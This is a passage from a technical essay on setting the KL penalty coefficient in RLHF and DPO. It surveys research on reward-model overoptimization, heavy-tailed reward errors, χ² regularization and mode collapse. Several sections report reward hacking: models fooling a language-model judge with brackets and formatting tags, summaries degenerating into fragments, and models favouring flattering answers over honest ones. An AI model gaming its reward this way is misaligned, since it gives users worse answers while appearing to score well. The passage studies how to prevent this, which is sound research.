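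The controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each step. The reward began to fall partway through the run because the divergence had grown so large that the penalty outweighed the reward. Ivison, Wang and colleagues note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that most recent implementations used a fixed coefficient. Lambert adds that TRL, a widely used training library, has since deleted its controller.

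Fixed values usually come from sweeps, in which developers try several coefficients and keep the best. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports an early sweep for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Human raters gave poor scores to models trained at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The choice of β mattered even though these models also trained on ordinary text during tuning, which is another way to preserve the original model's abilities.

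### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

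The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was d(a − bd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose the second formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

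The first formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.4. The best divergence, d², is then about 20, and the gold score there is 1.8. If a better proxy lowers b to 0.3, the best divergence rises to about 106 and the gold score to 3.1. A modest change in the quality of the reward can therefore greatly change how far a model should move. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, so the larger ones did better because their b was smaller.

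Almost all of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score leveled off earlier, but at each divergence the model reached, the score was the same as in a run without a penalty. They compare the effect to early stopping, which means ending training before the model overoptimizes.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. The theory predicts this, because π* has the highest proxy reward of any model with the same divergence, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the true reward.

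Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's limit on each step also slows the growth of the divergence, and they did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The experiment also covers only some of the faults in real feedback. The labels came directly from the gold score, so there was no target mismatch and no disagreement among raters. The proxy reward models were inaccurate because they were small or trained on too few comparisons.

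### Does the penalty add anything to early stopping?

The gold-score curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Experiments have supported the idea of a safe divergence less consistently. Gao and colleagues found that performance peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), however, similar divergences caused severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The paper also found that step limits could not replace the reference model for the 2.8-billion-parameter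 model, which kept drifting and eventually overoptimized even under an extremely tight limit.

A well-chosen β also doesn't remove the need for early stopping. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They tried six coefficients from 0 to 0.2 and selected 0.01. At the peak during training, the tuned model's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries under the gold reward model 55.8% of the time, but by the end they did so only 21.0% of the time. Some of the final summaries were little more than fragments separated by slashes.

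In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a penalty still helps when developers stop training early. They tuned Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions, using a learned reward model, and stopped each run according to its win rate during training. They also trained models on school math problems, graded by either an automatic answer check or a small language model. The table gives win rates for the instructions and accuracy for the math.

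| Source of reward | Model size | Before tuning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
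| Automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Ackermann and colleagues found that, at every size, a KL penalty improved on early stopping alone when a reward model provided the feedback. This weakens the practical advice that many would draw from Gao and colleagues, but it doesn't directly contradict their result, because Ackermann and colleagues did not compare models at equal divergences. Training without a penalty could fail badly when a language model was the judge, because models learned to fool it by adding brackets and formatting tags. When the feedback came from an automatic check, the penalty either didn't help or made results worse.

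The gradient penalty, which uses no reference model, did best in every row. It favors solutions where small changes to the model's weights barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a learned reward is more accurate at such solutions, but their proof assumes continuous actions, while text is made of discrete tokens.

In theory, m rounds of tuning at one β should give the same optimum as a single round at β/m. In practice, periodically resetting the reference to the current model raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter model, and no single β without resets could match it. Resets made almost no difference for one of the four models tested. The two procedures have the same optimum but reach different models along the way, so we can't fully predict the effect of β in a finite training run from the formula for π*.

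### A better reward model tolerates a smaller β

Ivison and colleagues used PPO to tune a 13-billion-parameter model with each of two reward models, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, trained on the same preference data. They tried KL coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank, so they used 0.05. The larger reward model was more robust to lower values, and they used 0.0325 with it.

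| Reward model | β | Average over 11 benchmarks | Math accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.05 | 62.2 | 53.0% | 26.1% |
| 70B | 0.0325 | 62.8 | 58.0% | 26.7% |

This agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. The exact ratio between the two coefficients is less informative, because Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the rewards, so the two reward models may have used different scales.

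A reward model's accuracy on a standard test such as RewardBench is also a poor guide to how far a developer can trust it. Ivison and colleagues trained a second 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data, and it scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for the first. But the language model tuned with the second reward model had a slightly lower average score, 61.6, than the one tuned with the first.

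The best β also depended on the evaluation. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses, the score was highest at the lowest β shown, while math accuracy fell. Ivison and colleagues point out that the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing them harder raised the AlpacaEval 2 score. The best stopping point varied too. Over three passes through the training prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, while math accuracy peaked after one pass and performance on instructions with checkable requirements peaked after half a pass. Tuning with a judge that shares the feedback's biases will therefore tend to give too small a β and too long a run.

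### The narrow range that works in DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β for two models with 7 billion parameters. They used about 64,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4 and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for GPT-4's preference for long answers. The table also shows how often each tuned Mistral model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in a pair than to the other response.

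| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Preferred response more probable (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4% |

Both models did best with β well below the usual 0.1, but halving the best β left Tulu 2 worse than before tuning, and halving it again made its output unusable. Ranking of known responses kept improving even as the quality of generated responses fell, so a developer who chose β by ranking accuracy would have set it too low.

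With a β of 0.01, the log-ratios of two responses must differ by 100 to match raters who choose one of them 73% of the time. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, this difference is only 0.33 per token, or a factor of 1.4 in each token's probability. But Liu and colleagues found that a small share of tokens changed much more than the rest, and that this share grew as β fell, which they think made the models unstable.

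Ivison and colleagues also chose 0.01 for DPO after trying 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later replaced the single coefficient for the whole dataset with a separate β for each training example. To avoid training a model for every candidate value, it approximates the models at nearby coefficients by combining the outputs of the current model and the reference model.

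### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers

*DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on long chains of reasoning, gives a correct answer +1 and any other answer −1. It drops the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes have no KL penalty either. When training agents to work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small KL coefficient made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero.

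If the check is perfect, there is a Bayesian argument for a very small KL coefficient β. A correct answer always passes and a wrong one never does, so counting the result more than once, as a small β does, doesn't change the conclusion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal model approaches the reference model conditional on a valid answer as β approaches zero. For example, if the reference model gives two valid answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and all other answers are invalid, the probabilities of the two valid answers approach 0.75 and 0.25.

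When β is exactly zero, however, every mixture of the two valid answers earns the same reward, so nothing in the objective preserves the rarer one. This may help explain why models trained on verified rewards often give less varied answers. They answer correctly more often on a single try, but sometimes solve fewer problems than the original model when both get many tries.

Real checks make mistakes, and a KL penalty doesn't necessarily compensate for them. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made the model less likely to give wrong answers that the check accepts. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the check accepts, which helps only if training without the penalty would have produced a worse mix. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*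 (2026) similarly notes that the penalty limits how far training moves the model, but not in which direction.

Some developers keep a KL penalty for reasons unrelated to the reward's accuracy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that it can stabilize asynchronous training, in which the model learns from responses written by an older version of itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also retains a KL term. But according to Lambert, the main concern in training agents is now drift from the model that generated the responses, not from the reference model. Over a long task, the copies of the model used for generating and training can come to assign different probabilities to the same token. Newer methods ignore tokens on which the two copies differ too much.

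### When β in the code is not β in the formula

Developers can't compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so they estimate it from sampled responses. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimators, K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π for each sampled token. Both equal the KL divergence on average, but the gradient used in training depends on where the estimate enters the calculation.

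| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable | Zero average gradient, unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, collapse | Biased gradient, stable |

When K1 is added directly to the loss, its average gradient is zero, so raising β adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference. Shah and colleagues found that this version became unstable at several coefficients, while the version with the correct gradient produced models that did better on both math and unrelated science questions.

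GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, usually adds K3 to the loss. By Shah and colleagues' formula, the average gradient of K3 for a single token equals that of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The optimum is therefore no longer a power posterior. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the usual penalty gives the better response more than 99.99% of the probability and the swapped one gives it about 95%, both at β = 0.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects K3 by reweighting the samples, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also reports better results from an unbiased gradient over whole responses.

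Standard GRPO also divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which changes the effective β from one prompt to the next. If half the answers to a question are correct, rewards of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it widens the gap between right and wrong answers to 2. If only 1% are correct, the gap becomes about 10. When the KL penalty is in the loss, a correct answer to the harder question therefore counts five times as much relative to the penalty, even though β is the same. Ackermann et al. and Ono et al. both used a variant without this division.

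### Why a published value rarely transfers

The best coefficient can vary widely even within one pipeline. Ono and colleagues used the same task, gold reward model and list of candidate coefficients for two language models of similar size. The best coefficient in the sweep was 0.01 for one model and 0.1 for the other. They trained the first model for four times as many steps and used a separate reward model for each, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

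Improving the reward model can matter more than adjusting β. Ono and colleagues first trained their reward model for one pass over the preference data. When they trained it for five passes and tuned β again, the smaller model's final win rate rose from 21% to 63%. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so a rule based only on that number would not have reflected the improvement.

A rule for β would therefore have to account for the scale and accuracy of the reward and for how training approaches its optimum. The sweeps avoid this by measuring the outcome directly, so their results are only as reliable as the judge. InstructGPT's developers used human raters, and Ono and colleagues used the gold reward model that had supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. If GPT-4 gives high scores to something users don't like, their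 sweep could select a β that makes the model worse for users while raising its score.

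## When can no KL coefficient repair the feedback?

A sweep finds the best coefficient on a list, but even that one may give a poor model. For a given reward and reference model, lowering β moves the optimum π* along a single path, from the reference model to a model that always gives the response with the highest reward. Choosing β only picks a point on that path. In the earlier example with the vague, careful and polished answers, the best point has an average true reward of 1.36, while always giving the careful answer would get 2. If the path contains no good model, no choice of β will give one, just as no learning rate could repair the logistic model that put the cutoff in the wrong place.

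### Rare responses with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive s.

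Suppose the error makes the proxy reward of the reference model's responses heavy-tailed, with a finite average. Then, for any reward M and any positive ε, there is a model whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a very high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward.
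3. Keep the relative probabilities of responses within each group, above and below t, as they were.

A fraction c/t of the responses now scores at least t, which raises the average score by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares a heavy tail with an exponential one for c = 10.

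| Threshold t | New probability above t | Divergence if P(U > t) was 1/t³ | Divergence if P(U > t) was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the model acts like the reference model all but one time in a million. Its average true reward is therefore almost the same as the reference model's, unless the true reward also has a heavy tail. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

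Raising β doesn't help, because the normalizing constant Z, the reference model's average of exp(U/β), is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum π*. Capping the divergence doesn't help either, since the constructed models can satisfy any cap. But training might never find such a model. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are only one family of high-scoring models, and that in practice the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together.

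If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, the penalty works well. The weight exp(U/β) is then a product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so tuning on the proxy gives the same distribution of true rewards as tuning on the true reward itself. Lowering β always helps, and the average true reward rises without limit if the true reward has no maximum. (For exponential tails, π* stops existing once β is small enough, so this result needs thinner tails, such as those of a normal distribution.)

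Independence is a strong assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of true reward. Optimizing the proxy still favors responses with large errors, and these all have true rewards of at most 1. The average true reward therefore approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which is a mistake, but its point stands.)

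To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues measured two public ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking language models. Producing the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same divergence, a model could restrict itself to the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of its ordinary responses.

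These results suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem today, although nobody can search all possible texts. The overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues still turn downward, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between the error and the true reward. Capping the reward removes heavy tails where they occur, but it can introduce a new error if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains.

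### Too few comparisons on rare responses

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons between responses from the reference model. The learned reward is least reliable for responses that rarely appear in this set. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a model away from these responses.

The reason is a limit on how errors carry over from the reference model to a tuned model π:

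average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × average squared error under π_ref), where C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. C(π) is 1 for the reference model and rises as π concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the average squared error under the reference model is 0.01, and the reference model gives a particular response one time in a thousand. The reward for that response could be wrong by as much as 3.2, because 3.2 squared, divided by 1,000, is about 0.01. A model that always gives the response has a C of 1,000 but a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.35, far less than the possible error, while a penalty of β times C would be 50.

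C equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. Huang and colleagues add the χ² divergence to the KL divergence and derive a new version of DPO, which they call χ²-preference optimization. Write z for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Ordinary DPO replaces the reward with β log z, apart from a constant. Under the combined penalty, the optimum instead satisfies

r(y) = β(z + log z) + a constant.

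The new loss therefore has z + log z wherever DPO has log z. It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms to a fixed range. Keeping the KL term ensures that the optimum never sets a probability to exactly zero, where the equation would fail.

With z in the equation, a response needs a much higher reward before its probability can rise far above the reference model's. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model with the KL penalty, but only up to roughly 11 times as likely with the combined penalty. The table applies each penalty separately to the three-response example, in which the reference model gives the polished answer, with its invented fact, 1% of the time.

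| β | Polished answer, KL | True reward, KL | Polished answer, combined | True reward, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.02 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | −0.51 | 0.05 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | −3.99 | 0.11 | 1.36 |

No KL coefficient gives a true reward above 1.36, but the combined penalty reaches 1.66. The combined penalty helps here because the reference model rarely gives the overrated answer. If the reference model gave that answer 40% of the time, tuning could raise its probability by a factor of at most 2.5, and the χ² term would do little to limit the increase.

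Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any model π the developer would like to match, the new method with a suitable β produces a model whose true reward falls short of π's by at most a multiple of √(C(π)/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons. DPO's guarantees depend on the largest value of C among all the models that training could produce. In one constructed problem, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n even with the best β for each n, compared with 1/√n for the new method. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls after a million comparisons would be 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for the new method.

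The multiple in the guarantee can be very large because it includes e^(2R), where R is the range of the true rewards. For R = 5, this factor alone is about 22,000. The best β also depends on C(π), and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n avoids the need to know C(π) but gives a weaker bound, with C(π) in place of its square root. The proof also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so it covers sampling error but not raters who contradict the model.

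In a preliminary test on summaries of Reddit posts, the new method was much less sensitive to bad settings.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, χ² version | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

However, DPO did about as well with its best settings. The 0.7-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The advantage in this test was small for a developer who can run a careful sweep.

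### When the language model can't express the reward

DPO can fail even when comparisons are plentiful and the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Its derivation assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the consequences.

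Each setting of the network's weights implies a reward for every response, β log(π/π_ref). If none of these implied rewards matches the true one, DPO selects the closest in KL divergence. Which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data, as in Pukdee and colleagues' result for reward models. Here, though, the limitation comes from the language model.

In the paper's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The model being trained has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make B more likely only by making A less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to favor A over C, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. The table shows the results for β = 1.

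| Pairs in the data | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Almost all A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| All three pairs equally | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Almost all A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

In the second row, the tuned model ranks A above B, although raters prefer B, and its average reward is lower than the reference model's. Changing β can't prevent this, since the average reward is below 1 at every positive θ. RLHF with a separate, accurate reward model can't produce a model with less reward than the reference model if training finds the optimum. The reference model is always an option and has no KL penalty, so any model that beats it on the penalized objective must earn a higher reward.

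Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the RLHF solution, so in the example A and B must receive the same number. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the model can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the free numbers supply. This gives θ = −0.5/β, which is in the right direction, regardless of which pair is most common, as long as some comparisons in the data involve B.

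The analysis treats the network as linear near the reference model, an approximation that is accurate only for large β. Developers mostly use small values, so it's uncertain how much of DPO's behavior the analysis explains in practice. Gopalan and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before tuning, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's free numbers may also have absorbed noise in the labels, so its gain over DPO doesn't prove that limited expressiveness caused DPO's lower accuracy.

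### Correct rewards, missing minorities

Even if the reward is exactly right and the model can represent anything, tuning with a small β can still remove answers that many people prefer, because it raises the raters' preference distribution to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a population that prefers one response to another by 80% to 20%. If the reference model is neutral, β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice a probability of 99.9999%.

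Setting β to 1 would restore the 80/20 split, but only because the reference model is neutral. If the reference model already gives the majority's choice 90% of the time, tuning at any β pushes it above 90%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove more generally that the usual objective doesn't reproduce the raters' distribution, and that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove this bias. They then ask which penalties would reproduce it exactly. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, only one does. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), so that the objective becomes

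E[r(y) − log π(y)].

The average of this bonus is the entropy of π, which measures how spread out π is. The optimum is the raters' own distribution under the Bradley–Terry model, which is proportional to exp(r(y)), and there is no coefficient to choose.

There is also no reference model to keep the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues tuned a small model this way, it produced gibberish, presumably because almost all possible strings are meaningless and the reward model is unreliable on them. They therefore added a heavy penalty on text that doesn't resemble natural language. The tuned model's divergence from the reward model's preferences was then 29% lower than with ordinary RLHF for one model and 41% lower for another.

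Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two effects of the KL penalty. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between π and π_ref, which is high when π produces text that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy of π. Giving the entropy its own weight α leads to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p*(y)^(1/α),

where p* is the raters' preference distribution. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the raters' preferences count once and the reference model counts a tenth as much. In the case where the reference model already favored the majority's choice 90% of the time, the tuned model would give that choice 83% of the time, close to the raters' 80%. This is the same as sampling whole responses from the ordinary tuned model at a temperature of α/β. Sampling one token at a time at high temperatures quickly produces non-words, and the new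 method degraded the text much less.

Whether a developer should want this depends on why raters disagree. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. A small β then works like a majority vote and removes errors. They got the best results with an α between β and 1. The same majority vote suppresses views that a fifth of the population holds when the question is about values.

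Minority answers can also disappear when there is no disagreement to represent. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers problems with several good solutions. If two solutions are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-reward solution more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two solutions have equal rewards, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at every β, so a correct solution that the reference model rarely finds stays rare. In one of the paper's examples, the better solution has a reward of 1 and the more common one 0.75, and their log-probabilities under the reference model are −5.95 and −4.05. After tuning, the two are equally likely only at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. With three good solutions,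 each pair would generally need a different β. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either.

Their repair changes the reward. It picks a threshold for a good response and finds the good response z that the reference model is most likely to give. Every good response y then receives the reward

R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)),

which makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. For two valid answers with reference probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, at β = 0.1, the rarer one needs a bonus of only 0.11.

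GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the standard objective, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1. With the modified reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The formula for π* implies that equal rewards preserve the original ratio, so training itself must have contributed to the collapse under the standard objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If each update treats that probability as fixed, training without a KL penalty leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards.

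### What a regret bound implies about β

The cases so far are specific failures. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a general limit on the damage from a misspecified reward model. In its setting, a prompt arrives in each of T rounds, and the learner samples a response, receives a noisy score for it and updates its estimate of the reward. No reward function available to the learner is exactly right, but the best one is within ζ of the truth for every prompt and response.

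Regret is the total amount by which the learner's penalized objective falls short of the optimum for the true reward at the same β. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

(1/β) × [d log(NT/δ) + Tζ²],

where N is the number of reward functions available, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The part with the logarithm comes from sampling error and typically becomes negligible per round as T grows. The part with ζ doesn't, so the learner may keep losing about ζ²/β in every round, however much feedback it collects.

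The form of this loss follows from the earlier derivation of π*. A model falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from π*. An error of size ζ in the reward changes log-probabilities by about ζ/β, which gives a divergence of up to about ζ²/(2β²) and so a loss of up to about ζ²/(2β). For ζ = 0.1, this is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 1. For tasks with H steps, the bound's error term also grows as H³, so errors could matter much more for agents that take many actions.

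This isn't a reason to make β large, because the optimum used to measure regret also changes with β. As β goes to infinity, both that optimum and the learner's model become the reference model, so the regret is zero although nothing has improved. The assumption about ζ also excludes the most dangerous errors. If the learned reward is within ζ of the truth everywhere, maximizing it with no penalty loses at most 2ζ of true reward. The penalty matters most when the error is small on common responses and large on a few rare ones, like the polished answer, whose proxy reward is too high by 7. Setting ζ to 7 to cover that error would make the bound useless. Hong and colleagues leave heavy tails, feedback from comparisons and weaker assumptions about the error to future work. Their algorithm also needs ζ as an input, though they suggest trying several values when it is unknown.

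### Which part of the objective to change

| Fault | What to change |
|---|---|
| Rare responses can have enormous proxy rewards | The reward, by giving it an upper limit |
| Few comparisons cover rare responses | The divergence, by adding a χ² term |
| The language model can't express the reward | The loss, with AuxDPO or a separate reward model |
| Legitimate disagreement disappears | The divergence, by weighting entropy separately |
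| Rare correct solutions stay rare | The reward, with a bonus for rarity |
| Raters reward the wrong thing | The reward, using information from outside the comparisons |

Some of these changes conflict. The χ² term holds back rare responses with high scores, while the bonus from GX-Chen and colleagues promotes them. In the three-response example at β = 1, suppose a developer counts every response with a proxy reward of at least 2 as good. With the bonus, the model gives the polished answer 45% of the time instead of 5%, and the average true reward falls from 1.35 to −0.91. The bonus is safe only if the threshold reliably separates good responses from bad, as an automatic check of a math answer nearly does. With a learned reward, a rare response that scores highly may be an overlooked solution or an error in the reward model, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

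Target mismatch is the hardest problem to address by changing the penalty or the loss. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one and the reference model favors neither, a model tuned at β = 0.1 gives the flattering answer 98% of the time with a KL penalty and 92% with the combined penalty. Preference matching reproduces the raters' 60%.

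## Can a small set of trusted judgments set β?

When raters reward the wrong thing, correcting the mistake requires information from outside their comparisons. A developer may have expert reviews or verified answers for only a few hundred responses. That is too little to train a new reward model but may be enough to choose β, which is a single number. The sweeps described earlier are an informal version of this approach.

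### A condition for the best β

Write r for the proxy reward and g for the true reward. The developer wants the β that maximizes

G(β) = E[g(x, y)],

averaged over prompts x and over responses y from the tuned model π*. (Lee and colleagues' Bayesian inference for η also uses separate calibration data, but it aims for accurate prediction instead of high reward.)

For a single prompt, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. As 1/β rises, log π*(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E[r], so responses with above-average proxy reward become more probable and the others less so. The true reward therefore changes at the rate

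dG/d(1/β) = E[g(r − E[r])] = Cov(g, r),

where the covariance is over the tuned model's own responses. While it is positive, lowering β raises the true reward. At the best β, unless that is zero or infinite, the proxy and true rewards are uncorrelated. In the example with the vague, careful and polished answers, this happens at β ≈ 0.88.

| β | Covariance | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.84 | 0.74 |
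| 1 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.73 | 1.02 |

At β = 0.88, the proxy reward still correctly ranks the careful answer above the vague one. But the model now gives the polished answer 6% of the time, and the error in that answer's score cancels the benefit of that ranking.

The covariance under the reference model is informative before any tuning. If it is negative, even a little tuning will do harm.

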